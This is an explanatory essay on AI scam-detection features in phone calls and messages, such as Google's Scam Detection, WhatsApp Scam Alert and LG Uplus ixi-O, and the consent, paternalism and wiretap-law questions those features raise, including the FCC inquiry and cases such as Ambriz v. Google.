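# Consent and paternalism when AI protects people in their private calls and messages

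## What protective AI does in calls and messages

Protective AI is software that analyses a person's calls or messages for signs of danger to that person and acts on what it finds. Most of it looks for fraud. Phone makers, messaging companies and mobile carriers now offer it to ordinary customers. Its responses range from showing a small red icon beside a message to hanging up on a caller automatically. Because the software examines private conversations and sometimes acts against what the user wants at that moment, it raises questions about when it may act and whose agreement it needs.

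*Staying One Step Ahead*, a Google company post about its Android phone software, describes a call that Majik B., an IT professional in Sunnyvale, California, took from what appeared to be his bank. The number looked right, the caller knew his name and address, and the story about a suspicious charge made sense to him. He stayed on the line longer than he normally would, until his phone warned him that he might be talking to a scammer. He hung up, opened his bank's app and found no fraudulent charge. Google picked an example that ended well, and one example cannot show how often the warnings are right. It does show that the software is meant to catch scams that people miss, even when they are careful and have a technical background, as he was and did.

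### A call under Scam Detection

The warning came from Scam Detection, a feature of Google's Phone app that was first offered to American beta testers in November 2024. By the start of December 2026, it worked on eligible Google Pixel phones in 15 markets and on some Samsung Galaxy phones in the US, Canada, India and Japan (Sharma, 2026, *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates*).

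According to Google's help page *Use Scam Detection*, call analysis is off by default, and the user has to turn it on in the Phone app's settings. Majik got his warning only because someone had already done this on his phone.

Even when turned on, the feature skips most conversations. It never runs on calls with saved contacts. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* says that, among the remaining calls, it applies only to those that "could potentially be scams", which implies that calls are sorted before their speech is analyzed. When the feature is active, both people hear a beep at the start of the call and every few minutes after that.

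The analysis runs on the user's own phone and sends no content elsewhere, an approach called on-device processing. Pixel 9 and later phones use Gemini Nano, a small version of Google's Gemini AI model, and older Pixels use simpler models. The software compares the conversation with patterns that scammers commonly follow. Google (2024) gave the examples of a caller who claims to be from the user's bank and asks for an urgent transfer because of an alleged account breach, and a caller who wants payment in gift cards before completing a delivery. Each part of these conversations is innocent enough on its own, since banks do call their customers and people do buy gift cards. The conversations are suspicious because they combine a claimed authority, a reason to hurry and a payment that is hard to get back.

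If the software rates a scam as highly likely, the phone sounds a tone, vibrates and shows a notice with two buttons. "Not a scam" dismisses the alert and "End call" hangs up. The user decides whether to end the call, and can also switch the feature off for that call from the in-call menu.

Google states that the phone stores no audio or transcript, sends none to the company, and keeps nothing that anyone could retrieve after the call. This is good for privacy, but a user who hangs up on a real bank clerk because of an alert has no record of which words triggered it, and so has little evidence to support a complaint.

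### Messages and the opposite default

Unlike the feature for calls, Scam Detection in Google Messages, Google's texting app, is on by default. It is part of the broader Spam Protection setting, which users can turn off. Google notifies users when the setting comes on. As with calls, the feature analyzes only conversations with people outside the user's contacts. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it shows a warning in the conversation. The user can dismiss the warning or report and block the sender. Reporting sends the sender's details and recent messages to Google and mobile carriers.

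Call analysis is opt-in (off until the user turns it on), while message analysis is opt-out (on until the user turns it off). Google says it treats them differently because call audio is more ephemeral than messages, which phones store anyway. This reason has some merit. A program that scans a stored text takes nothing new from the conversation, whereas speech normally leaves no record, and few callers expect a program to analyse it. But the reason concerns only privacy, not the size of the danger. Google wrote in 2024 that phone calls were scammers' favourite method, so its default leaves users without analysis on the channel it considered the worst.

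Claims about on-device processing also need qualifying. Google says that Scam Detection in Messages keeps all message processing on the phone. By Google's own account, however, the wider Spam Protection setting uploads any web address in a message to check whether the link is malicious. It may also briefly process the contents of unencrypted messages, which helps phones that cannot run the filter themselves. Since October 2026, Google Messages has also offered an opt-in Enhanced Protection mode alongside the existing Standard Protection (Li, 2026, *Google Messages rolling out Enhanced Protection mode against spam and scams*). The new mode sends some analysis to AI models in the cloud.

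For other companies' chat apps, Pixel phones instead scan the notification that appears when a message arrives. They mark a suspicious one with a red icon and a "Likely scam" button, according to Google's *Protect yourself with spam & scam detection on your Pixel phone*. This too is on by default, and the message stays on the phone unless the user chooses to share it. The feature gives no alerts once the user is inside the chat app. In September 2026 Google partly closed that gap for American Pixel owners by having its keyboard show the warning while the user types a reply, according to Ubergizmo's *Your Pixel Phone Can Warn You About Likely Chat Scams* (2026). Simons's *Your Android phone is getting these 4 new anti-scam features* (2026) reported that Google announced notification warnings a month later for phones from Motorola, OnePlus, Xiaomi and several other makers.

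### From a label to a visit from the police

The detector is the part of a protective system that flags calls or messages that look dangerous. Engineers choose the system's response separately, and they could attach the same detector to a very gentle response or a very forceful one.

The mildest intervention is a label, which marks a message, number or notification and changes nothing else. The user can read a message labelled "Likely scam" without touching the button. A warning is more intrusive because it comes before or during a contact and is meant to get the user's attention, as Majik's was, but the user can still carry on at once.

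An interruption pauses a call, message or action until the user chooses to continue. When a user of the South Korean carrier SK Telecom's calling app dials a number the app has marked as suspicious, a pop-up asks whether to go ahead with the call, Financial News (2025) reported. Scammers sometimes talk a victim into dialling a code that forwards the victim's calls, and with them any one-time passwords, to another phone. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*, described a new Android warning that appears before such a code takes effect. Android also warns users who open a banking app while sharing their screen with an unsaved number, according to Android Central's *Android now warns before you open banking apps during risky calls*.

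A block temporarily takes away the user's choice. It can stop a whole contact, as when Android automatically ends a call falsely presented as coming from a participating bank. It can also stop a single action and let the conversation continue. During calls with unknown contacts, Android prevents users from switching on accessibility services or switching off Play Protect, its scanner for harmful apps. In December 2026 Google added Developer options, a menu of technical settings, to these restrictions. Sharma explains that scammers coach people through such changes over the phone to gain access to their devices and data.

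The most far-reaching intervention is to tell a third party. LG Uplus, another South Korean carrier, monitors its network for customers whose phones have connected to servers that criminals use to spread malicious apps. It blocks the connection and shares the data with the police, and its staff accompany Seoul police officers on visits to likely victims, according to *Real-time on-device vishing detection and anti-deepvoice protection*, a case study from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. ("Vishing" is phishing by voice.) A milder version would alert a trusted contact whom the user has named in advance. In either case, the user cannot take back what the third party has learned.

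This ordering is only rough. A ban on opening Developer options during a phone call is a block, but it doesn't affect most people because they never open that menu. A warning can do more harm if it sounds during a call from a real hospital and the patient hangs up. Much also depends on whether and how easily the user can override a warning, interruption or block. "Not a scam" is an override that takes one tap. Users can't override a block when it happens, though they may be able to change a setting later.

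### What the caller says and who the caller is

Scam Detection relies on content (what people say or write). Other systems don't examine the content, but look at the conversation's origin (who is really calling) or at traffic (the pattern of calls, messages and connections across a network).

Google's fake call detection is an example of an origin check. *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026) introduced it as a defence against callers who fake a relative's number and clone the relative's voice with AI. When a saved contact calls, the contact's phone sends a silent, encrypted confirmation to the user's phone. If no confirmation arrives, the user's phone queries the contact's real device. If that device replies that it is not making a call, the user sees a warning with advice to hang up. The feature does not need to analyse the conversation.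 It is on by default, but it works only if both people use Google's Phone app and have RCS, a newer standard for text messages. Sharma reports that it flagged more than a million suspected fake calls between June and December 2026, but this figure does not measure how many were actually fake.

Google's *Protect yourself from likely scam calls* describes a similar check that banks can take part in, where the phone queries the bank's own app to find out whether the bank is really calling.

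What Majik's caller said was ambiguous at first, because real banks also call about suspicious charges. An origin check could have shown in seconds whether the call came from the bank, if Majik's bank took part and he had its app. But a man might call from his own number under a false name and court his victim for three months before he mentions an investment. An origin check would find nothing, because the call does come from the phone it appears to come from. The fraud would show up only in what he says, or perhaps in traffic patterns, if the same number is in touch with hundreds of strangers.

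Voice analysis falls between the two. In February 2026, South Korea's science ministry urged the public to use call detectors from Samsung and the country's three mobile carriers. According to Asia Business Daily's *Voice Phishing Surging Over Lunar New Year*, the LG Uplus app compares a caller's voice with the voiceprints of reported criminals and also tests whether the voice is synthetic. Both checks concern who is speaking, but the app has to process the sound of the call to make them, so for someone worried about privacy it belongs with content analysis.

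The distinction between checking origin and analyzing content matters for consent because an origin check is less intrusive, and a definite answer from the other phone is better evidence than suspicious wording. Google's call settings fit this reasoning because the exchange between phones is on by default and speech analysis is off. Its message settings do not, because content analysis is also on by default.

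### Other systems in late 2026

Apple's Call Screening does almost nothing to assess the caller. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* says that the iPhone answers calls from unknown numbers, asks for a name and a reason, and rings only after the caller has replied. The user reads the reply and decides whether to pick up. The feature is off by default, according to iGeeksBlog's *How to Use Call Screening on iPhone in iOS 26*.

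Meta, which owns WhatsApp, released the app's Scam Alert feature to a limited group of beta testers in August (Meta, 2026). When a user turns it on, the app downloads a model, trained on scam conversations that other users have reported, to check incoming messages from non-contacts. Warnings appear in the chat, but the other person cannot see them. Bitdefender reported that Meta was testing a comparable feature, on by default, in Messenger in October 2025. LG Uplus's calling app, ixi-O, converts speech to text on the phone and passes it to a small language model. The carrier trained that model on anonymised records of real phishing crimes from the police and the national forensic service, according to GSMA's *Real-time On-device Vishing Detection and Anti-DeepVoice Protection* (2025).

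| System | Default | Where the analysis happens | Strongest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Call Screening | Off | The iPhone collects the caller's answer; the user judges it | Delays ringing until the caller answers; an optional setting sends all unsaved numbers to voicemail |
| WhatsApp Scam Alert (limited beta) | Off | On the phone | Warning in the chat |
| Messenger scam detection (in testing, October 2025) | On | Automatic check in Messenger; AI review of recent messages if the user submits them | Warning, with advice on blocking or reporting |
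| LG Uplus ixi-O | Requires the carrier's calling app | On the phone | Sound alert and pop-up during the call |

Neither Google's Scam Detection nor any system in the table ends a conversation because of what somebody says in it. When companies do block something, they mostly rely on origin or traffic, or they block a risky action during any call with a stranger, whatever is said. Ordinary spam filtering is the main exception, since Google Messages moves suspected spam into a separate folder without asking.

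Processing "on the phone" can also cover quite different arrangements. WhatsApp users can consult a log of which messages the model scanned and the results, and Meta publishes the model so that outside researchers can test whether it looks for anything besides scams. Meta receives only approximate totals of warnings and of users' responses to them, unless a user chooses to share more. Google's call feature keeps no record of conversations, which protects privacy more simply but leaves less to inspect. One app may also process some data on the phone and some on servers. Asia Business Daily's *LG Uplus* reports that the company has acknowledged that some functions of its ixi-O app run on servers, although its phishing detection does not.

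### Consent and paternalism

In medical ethics and data protection law, valid consent broadly has to be informed, voluntary, specific and revocable. If a woman reads that Scam Detection will analyse her calls with unknown numbers, turns it on without pressure from anyone, and knows she can turn it off at any time, even during a call, she has consented to that analysis. Because consent is specific, she has not also agreed to let her carrier pass the results to the police. If her son turned the feature on while setting up her phone and never told her, she has not consented to the analysis either, even if she would be glad to have it.

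Consent is harder to judge when a feature is on by default. A notice and an off switch give the user some information and a way to refuse, but people dispute whether doing nothing counts as agreeing. The other person on the call matters too. Google plays a beep to alert the caller that something is running, but nobody asks for the caller's permission, and many callers won't know what the beep means.

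Intervention is paternalistic when it is done without a person's consent and for that person's own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), the classic argument against paternalism, John Stuart Mill held that society may use power over adults against their will only to prevent harm to others. On this view, a phone company that knows a customer is about to make a foolish but legitimate investment may advise against it but may not cut off the call. Mill did allow intervention when someone is unaware of a danger. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, since he does not want to fall into the river. If the danger is possible but not certain, Mill thought others may only warn him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to reflect. That last exception might well cover someone whom a caller has kept frightened for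 an hour.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gave a more exact definition. An act is paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, is done without that person's consent, and is done only because the actor believes it will benefit that person. A phone that hangs up on a caller its owner wants to hear, purely to save the owner's money, meets all three conditions. It would not meet the consent condition if the owner had asked for such blocks beforehand. If the carrier's real aim were to cut its own refund bill, the block would not meet the motive condition and would need some other justification.

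Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), distinguished soft paternalism from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism permits interference only where a person's choice is uninformed, deceived or otherwise not fully voluntary, or where a short delay is needed to find out whether it is. For example, a woman may be about to move her savings to a "safe account" because she believes her bank is on the line. A phone that interrupts the call does not override her considered choice, because she has chosen to obey her bank and the caller is not her bank. Feinberg doubted that such interference should be called paternalism at all. Hard paternalism also permits interference with a choice that is both informed and voluntary. For example, a man may have heard from his bank and his brother that an investment seller is probably a crook, understand the odds, and still want to risk £500. If his phone blocks the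 seller's number for his own good, that is hard paternalism.

These two people are easy to distinguish in theory but may look alike to a scam detector on a phone, since both would tap "Not a scam" and say they knew what they were doing. The detector estimates whether the caller is a fraudster. It has no direct evidence of whether the user has seen through the fraud, which is what soft paternalism depends on.

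Some people think software should examine a person's calls or messages only after that person turns it on. Others want warnings to be on by default, with the option to switch them off. Some would go further and let the system block some contacts without the user's agreement, while the strongest opponents don't want software to judge private conversations at all, even if it only gives warnings.

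## The case for asking the user first

Some people hold that no software should analyse a conversation until the person it protects has asked for it. People use the phone to hear test results, talk to a lawyer, or tell a sister about a divorce. A program that looks for fraud has to process all of this speech to find the small part that is fraudulent. Switching it on is a decision about the user's private life, so on this view only the user should make it.

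The argument is stronger because a phone company has time to ask. Mill's bystander at the unsafe bridge has no time to give a warning, but a customer may own her phone for months before a scammer calls. During those months, the company could describe the software and ask whether she wants it, and she could answer calmly. The urgency of a scam call may excuse acting without her agreement during the call, but it can't excuse the company's failure to ask her earlier.

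Her agreement also means that the software is not paternalistic, in Dworkin's sense, when it later interferes. If she turned on scam warnings knowing that some would be wrong, the software is carrying out her decision even when it irritates her with an alert in the middle of a call. Asking first makes her the one who authorises the software, but it does not settle how forceful the software may then be.

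### What 26 groups asked the FCC to forbid

In August 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, asked for public comment on software that analyses live calls for signs of fraud. Twenty-six consumer, privacy and legal aid groups responded in October with a joint filing, the National Consumer Law Center's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), written with the Electronic Privacy Information Center. They urged the FCC to prohibit any technology that would listen to, download or record subscribers' calls or texts at the network level. Many of the groups give free legal help to people on low incomes, and all of them said that stopping scam calls was a high priority, but they wanted carriers to have no access to the content of calls unless customers gave "express, explicit,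 and affirmative permission".

Part of their case is about security. Each of the three largest American carriers had recently suffered at least one data breach affecting a million or more subscribers. In September 2024 AT&T settled an FCC investigation into a breach at one of its vendors. Five days before the filing, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers linked to China had targeted American wiretap systems. The groups argued that a system for listening to everybody's calls would attract the same kind of attacker.

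The rest of their case does not depend on a security breach. The groups define a security failure as access the company did not authorise, and a privacy failure as access the subscriber did not authorise, whether or not the company did. By that definition, a carrier that scanned calls without asking would fail its customers on privacy even if its security were perfect.

Their main example is the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. People report using it because they feel that what they say there is safe, and the groups feared that callers who suspected surveillance would speak less freely or not call at all. Crisis centres are also supposed to ring people back, and a scanner could pick up those calls too. This applies to software on phones as well as to networks, because few people save a crisis centre's number, so a rule like Google's that exempts saved contacts would not exempt the call back.

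The other examples are medical and legal. American health privacy law allows doctors to give patients test results and instructions by phone, and many do. Clients tell lawyers things by phone that a court could not force either of them to reveal. The groups thought scanning would undermine a client's confidence in such a call, even if nobody misused the information it detected.

They didn't measure how many people scanning would put off, which must depend on whether callers know about it and believe the carrier's assurances. Still, a crisis line wouldn't have to lose many callers for the loss to be serious. The security argument is strong against a carrier's central system. It is much weaker against a phone that analyses speech and keeps none of it, because someone who breaks into the carrier would then find no conversations to steal.

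The groups said that programs on a user's own device carried substantially less risk than interception in the network, provided the user could turn them off at any time. But they asked the FCC to rule that such programs must not come pre-installed on a phone or be added by a software upgrade. They wanted the user to choose the program after buying the phone, from a separate offer with a prominent and plainly worded description. The products they named as tolerable also do less than Google's Scam Detection. YouMail sends unknown callers to voicemail and transcribes the message, while Hiya and RoboKiller rely on information about the caller or answer the call to screen it.

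Google's call feature only partly meets this standard, because it is opt-in but built into the phone's own calling app. The message feature meets neither part of the standard, because it is not opt-in and is built into the phone's own messaging app.

### What the user would need to know

Consent means little if the person doesn't know what she is agreeing to. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the document the 26 groups were answering, lists many questions about how these systems handle data. A careful user would want most of them answered too.

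She would need to know what the software looks for. The name "Scam Detection" gives the general idea, and Google's examples of urgent bank transfers and gift cards help. She still wouldn't know whether a pushy but legal sales call counts. She would also need to know what the software may do when it finds something, since a warning, a block and a message to her daughter each need separate permission.

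The FCC asked whether systems store call data and for how long, whether they share it and why, whether consumers can see, correct or delete it, and whether developers train their models on calls. A notice for Google's call feature could answer most of these questions briefly, but one for Google Messages, which sends some data to the company, would need more detail than "on-device".

Current notices are weakest on error rates. Google tells users that Scam Detection "is not 100% accurate" and that it cannot catch every scam, but its help page gives no rate for either kind of mistake. That wording would be true whether one alert in a thousand were false or nine in ten. A user deciding whether to turn the feature on needs to know roughly how many alerts are real scams (the detector's precision) and how many scams pass without an alert (which depends on its recall). A surgeon who said only that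 an operation was not always successful would not have informed the patient. Google could publish a range to allow for variation between phones, countries and months. Meta has released its WhatsApp model, so researchers can measure its errors, which will help ordinary users once someone publishes the results.

Consent also has to remain valid as the software changes. Google warns that scammers constantly alter their tactics, so a detector that never changed would get steadily worse. If users were asked for permission at every update, they would soon tap "yes" without reading, so it makes more sense to ask again only when the software begins to look for something other than fraud, act more forcefully, or send data somewhere new. Google did roughly this with the opt-in Enhanced Protection mode in Google Messages. On its help page for call detection, Google doesn't state whether users would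 get a similar choice if that feature changed.

### The person who agreed to nothing

Even a perfectly informed user can consent only for herself. A program that monitors her calls also analyses the words of the caller, who may be a nurse, a debt adviser or an old friend with a new number.

In the United States, the federal Wiretap Act, which Congress extended to electronic communications in 1986, bans the intentional interception of calls and messages. But it generally permits interception if one participant consents, as Bleicher and Landis (2026) explain in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*. This exception does not apply if the purpose of the interception is to commit a separate crime or civil wrong. A user who turns on a scam detector gives the one consent that federal law requires. If the feature was already running and she never noticed, the company has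 to argue that her silence was consent or that the software intercepted nothing.

Carriers have their own exception for activity necessary to provide the service. It allows them to listen at random to customers' calls only for mechanical or quality checks. A carrier might argue that removing fraud is part of providing a decent phone service. The National Consumer Law Center and its co-signatories argue that quality checks concern whether the line works, and that an exception broad enough to cover scanning everyone's conversations would make the ban meaningless.

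Several states go further and require all-party consent, meaning everyone in a conversation must agree before anyone intercepts or records it. The groups listed California, Florida, Illinois, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania among them. They thought these laws would apply even to an app the user had chosen to install. Such an app would need to tell the caller clearly what was happening, and would probably need to remind the user too.

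Google's beep gives the caller some notice, but it's hard to say how much. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, one of the cases that Bleicher and Landis describe, a woman rang a Chipotle restaurant and heard that the call "will be recorded". She complains that nobody told her an outside AI company was receiving the call and using it for its own purposes. A caller learns far less from a beep than she did from that sentence. But Google says it receives nothing from Scam Detection, so there is less to disclose.

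Article 5 of the European Union's ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 law, requires member states to prohibit anyone other than the users from listening to, tapping or storing communications, unless the users concerned consent or a law authorises it. The plural "users" most naturally means the people at both ends of the conversation. Since December 2020 the rule has covered messaging apps as well as telephone companies. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent in EU law, so a carrier that scanned calls by default could not treat customers' failure to object as consent.

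Software on the recipient's phone is harder to classify. The recipient is a user and may listen to her own calls, and a company could argue that her phone is only helping her do so. The same article also requires consent before anyone stores or gains access to information on a person's device, unless this is strictly necessary to provide a service the person has explicitly requested. A person has requested a scam detector if she turned it on, but not if it was already running when she got the phone. Lawyers can still argue about whether analysis that never leaves the phone gives anyone "access" at all.

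### Whether a phone's own software intercepts the call

American courts dealt with a similar question long before AI. California's wiretap law exempts the parties to a conversation, so liability depends on whether a listening device belongs to a party or counts as a third party. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California drew on two older California cases. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man recorded his own phone call, and the court found no violation because the other speaker knew he was listening. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked someone to listen in secretly while she talked to her ex-husband. California's Supreme Court held that this could break the law even though she had invited the listener. It distinguished repeating a conversation afterwards from relaying it at once to an unannounced second listener,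 "whether that auditor be a person or mechanical device".

Defenders of phone-based detectors would like *Rogers* to be the model, with the detector treated as a tape recorder that the user has bought and that keeps no recording. Critics can point to *Ribas*, since a detector is mechanical, follows the call as it happens, and is used at the choice of only one side. The comparison with *Ribas* is weakened because Google's detector announces itself, however poorly, and reports what it has found only to the user.

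Modern cases have mostly concerned companies that supply AI to businesses. The best known is *Ambriz v. Google*, a proposed class action over Google Cloud Contact Center AI, which can talk to a business's callers itself, or transcribe calls and suggest replies to human staff. Misael Ambriz had called Verizon's customer service, and argued that Google had listened in without consent. In June 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the complaint but allowed him to amend it. In February 2025, the court let the amended case go ahead.

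That decision depended on who counts as an outsider to the call. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) describes two tests that courts have used. Under the extension test, a software supplier is an extension of its client, like the client's tape recorder, unless it uses the data for its own purposes. Under the capability test, it is a third party if it can use the data for its own purposes, whether or not it does. The judge in *Ambriz* chose the capability test. California's law already has a separate clause about using intercepted information, and she saw no reason to read a requirement of use into the clauses about intercepting it. Google's terms allowed it to use call data for its own purposes with the client's permission, which was enough to make the capability plausible.

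Google had also argued that the software was not a "person" and so could not have broken the law. The judge replied that Google, a corporation, is legally a person and had acted through its technology. If that reasoning holds, phone makers cannot avoid liability merely by arguing that software did the listening.

Other judges have followed the capability test. The judge in *Taylor*, a case about an AI system that took a woman's pizza order, adopted it in August 2025. Holland & Knight (2026) report a later decision about Invoca, a company whose software analyses calls. The court accepted that undisclosed "phrase-spotting", AI analysis and sentiment detection by a third party were enough for an eavesdropping claim to proceed. A scam detector also looks for telling phrases and patterns, so the comparison is plausible.

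These rulings decide only that a case may continue, and at that stage judges have to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Showing that a vendor could read messages may not be enough to win the case. In *Gutierrez v. Converse*, the federal appeals court for the western states upheld judgment against a woman who had used a shoe company's chat service. According to Mayer Brown (2025), her evidence showed at most that the company's vendor could read her messages, not that it had accessed them in transit.

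The parties in *Ambriz* are now arguing about consent. In June 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss a third amended complaint (MLex, *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails*, 2026). It argued that Home Depot, Uber, Discover and Verizon had told callers that outside providers record and assist with calls. The plaintiffs replied in August that Google cannot rely on other companies' policies to show consent (MLex, *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say*, 2026). Google's reply of 10 September is the latest known step (MLex, *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case*, 2026), and no ruling on the motion was known by early December.

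If a court applied the capability test to Scam Detection, Google would have a better defence than it had in *Ambriz*. Google says it never receives the audio or a transcript, so it would have no call content to use. A plaintiff could object that Google writes the software and could change it in an update. But this would greatly broaden the test, since any phone maker could in principle release an update that listened to calls.

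A closer parallel is *Chamberlain v. Granola*, also discussed by Bleicher and Landis. Granola's meeting software runs on one participant's computer and transcribes live audio from the microphone and speakers. According to the complaint, the company advertises that other participants won't see a bot in the meeting. Notifying them is optional, and on some plans Granola uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out. The plaintiff argues that breaking California's all-party rule is itself the wrongful purpose that cancels one-party consent under federal law. If courts accept this, one person's consent would in effect no longer satisfy federal law where state law requires everyone's. Google's position is stronger because Scam Detection produces no lasting transcript and makes a noise. But *Chamberlain* shows that a product can face a lawsuit even if it runs on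 a participant's own device.

An off switch can also affect who can sue. In *Thele v. Google*, users complained that Google had turned on Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet by default. In July 2026 a judge dismissed their complaint, partly because they had not identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed. The users also could not seek an order against the features, because they could turn the features off. They have since amended the complaint. A caller whose voice passes through someone else's detector cannot turn it off, so the reasoning about the off switch would not apply to her.

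### People who never turn it on

The most practical objection to asking first is that the people in greatest danger may be the least likely to say yes. To turn on Google's call feature, a user has to open the Phone app's menu, go into the settings and select Scam Detection. A widower who has never opened those settings gets no warning when a caller pretends to be from his bank. The people who look for the feature may well be those who already distrust strangers on the phone. Defaults strongly affect how many people use any feature, so many people could be left out.

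Some of this is an objection to hiding the question. A phone could ask every owner directly, perhaps after the first call from an unknown number, with "yes" and "no" buttons of the same size. The widower would then at least see the choice. Meanwhile, origin checks, which don't listen to the conversation, can run for everyone.

The 26 groups' proposal makes the problem worse than necessary. They had good reason to separate the choice from the purchase, since people setting up a new phone agree to almost anything to get it working. But if the program can't come pre-installed, the widower has to know that such programs exist, pick one and install it, and he might pick badly. The FCC worried about "unscrupulous purveyors" of call detection apps who would violate their customers' privacy. A built-in feature that stays off until he agrees protects his right to decide and spares him that search.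 The ban on pre-installation seems to add little to consent here and could reduce safety considerably.

Even a well-designed question would leave some people unprotected. Supporters of asking first have to accept this, and most can. They think a man who understands the offer is entitled to decline it, just as he may refuse a burglar alarm. The case is harder when someone dismisses the question because he doesn't understand it, and better wording will only partly help him. But his confusion isn't evidence that he would have agreed, so a company that switches the feature on for him is guessing. How much harm the guess would prevent depends on how accurate the warnings are and whether people act on them.

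### The fraudster's veto

If the all-party rule required every caller to give permission, a fraudster could block scam detection by refusing. In 2024, the FCC asked whether requiring callers' consent would allow malicious actors "to effectively veto" the use of detection. It would if consent meant that the caller had to press a button first, and nobody who wants scam detection to work can defend that version of the rule.

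Notice is a weaker requirement, and the objection does not rule it out. If the phone tells the caller that software is checking the call, an honest caller can ask about it, continue, or hang up and write instead. A fraudster can hang up too, which is good for the user. The drawback is that he might instead persuade her to move to an app without a detector. A short spoken sentence would inform people better than Google's beep, though many users would be embarrassed to have one played during an ordinary call, such as one with their dentist.

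California's law may require consent from fewer fraudsters than it appears to. In June 2026, in a case against Papa John's and a call centre operator, a federal magistrate judge ruled that the section requiring consent to record cellphone and cordless calls does not apply when either party is using an internet calling system (Daily Journal, *Federal judge limits California call-recording law to traditional phones*, 2026). Scammers often call over the internet, but so do many clinics and charities, so the ruling also removes that section's protection from honest callers. Other sections of the law still apply.

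The FCC raised a better alternative to asking the caller's permission, which was to limit what the software may do with the caller's words. It asked whether to restrict detection tools from recording calls, keeping transcripts or related data, disclosing what people said, or using the analysis for anything except deciding whether to warn the recipient. Limits like these protect a nurse who doesn't know what the beep means, and they don't let a fraudster block the analysis by refusing permission. The user's own consent is still needed, because she may not want her calls analysed even under strict limits. The case for asking first is therefore easiest to defend when the user must agree and the caller gets notice and fixed protections but no veto.

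The FCC has not adopted such limits. Its inquiry only gathered views, and there is no sign that it led to a rule on analysing the content of calls. The agency's later robocall proposals have concentrated on where calls come from and who carries them. In October 2025 the FCC (2025) proposed that blocking systems take account of whether a call began outside the United States. In April 2026 Carr (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, complained that some of the companies that put calls onto the network were not vetting their customers well enough. In July the FCC (2026) proposed stricter filing rules for the database in which phone companies must register before their calls can reach American networks. These measures could reduce fraudulent calls without anyone listening to them, but they would not give callers a say in what happens when a phone analyses their conversation.

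## The case for warnings that are on by default

Supporters of default warnings start with people like a widower who never opens his phone's settings. They want his phone, from the day he buys it, to check messages and calls from strangers and warn him when something looks like fraud. He could ignore any warning or turn the feature off entirely.

Few people change their settings, so turning warnings on by default reaches the many who would have agreed if asked, and anyone who objects can turn them off. A warning also gives users a little more information without taking away any of their options. Email providers have filtered spam by default for decades, and filtering is more forceful than a warning because it moves messages out of sight.

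### Libertarian paternalism

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed a theory of this kind of arrangement and called it libertarian paternalism. *Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003) counts a policy as paternalistic if someone selects it to influence people's choices in a way that will make them better off, and as libertarian if people stay free to opt out. Their longer companion article, *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003), calls this a weak form of paternalism because choices are "not blocked or fenced off". Dworkin's definition is narrower, since it requires interference with someone's liberty. A default warning is paternalistic by Thaler and Sunstein's definition but probably not by Dworkin's.

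Their standard example is a cafeteria whose director notices that the order of the food affects what customers take. She has to put it in some order, and she could choose one that is good for the customers, a random one, or one that makes them as fat as possible. Hardly anyone would recommend the last two. Putting fruit before dessert doesn't coerce anyone. A phone maker is in much the same position, because scam warnings have to be on or off when the phone leaves the factory, and most owners will keep whichever setting they get.

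Thaler and Sunstein also reject the assumption that people nearly always choose what is best for them. In the longer article they suggest that people choose better when they have experience and good information, as with ice cream flavours, than when they lack both, as with medical treatments or investments. Responding to a skilful scam is more like choosing an investment, because most people have seen many clumsy scams but few skilful ones, and much of what a victim knows about the situation comes from the scammer.

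Thaler and Sunstein want planners to choose defaults by comparing costs and benefits where they can. The comparison seems to favour message warnings, because an unnecessary warning often takes only a moment's attention while a missed scam can cost someone their savings, though the total depends on how often each happens. Where planners can't make the comparison, Thaler and Sunstein offer rougher methods. Planners could use the default most people would pick if they had to choose, require everyone to choose, or use the default that the fewest people opt out of.

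That last test works better for pensions than for phones. An employee whose firm enrolled her in a savings plan can see the deduction on her payslip, so if she stays in, she has probably accepted it. A scan of incoming texts is invisible until it finds something. Google notifies users when its message setting comes on, but people swipe notifications away unread, so a low opt-out rate could mean that users are content with the setting or that they don't know it is on.

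### How much difference a default makes

The best-known figures on defaults come from 401(k) plans, which are American workplace pensions. Employees usually had to return a form to join, but under automatic enrolment they joined unless they opted out. They received the same information either way. Thaler and Sunstein cite a 2001 study by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea in which automatic enrolment raised initial enrolment from 49% to 86%. Where employers topped up the contributions, most employees eventually joined under either system, so the default mainly made them join sooner.

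For fraud warnings, the main benefit of a default may be that people join sooner. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *I know my data doesn’t leave my phone*, interviewed 30 South Koreans about apps that analyse calls on the phone itself for voice phishing. Thirteen thought such apps effective, and seven of those said they would install one. Of these seven, four knew someone who had been through a phishing incident and three had nearly fallen victim themselves. The sample is tiny, but the finding fits the suspicion that people seek protection after a scare.

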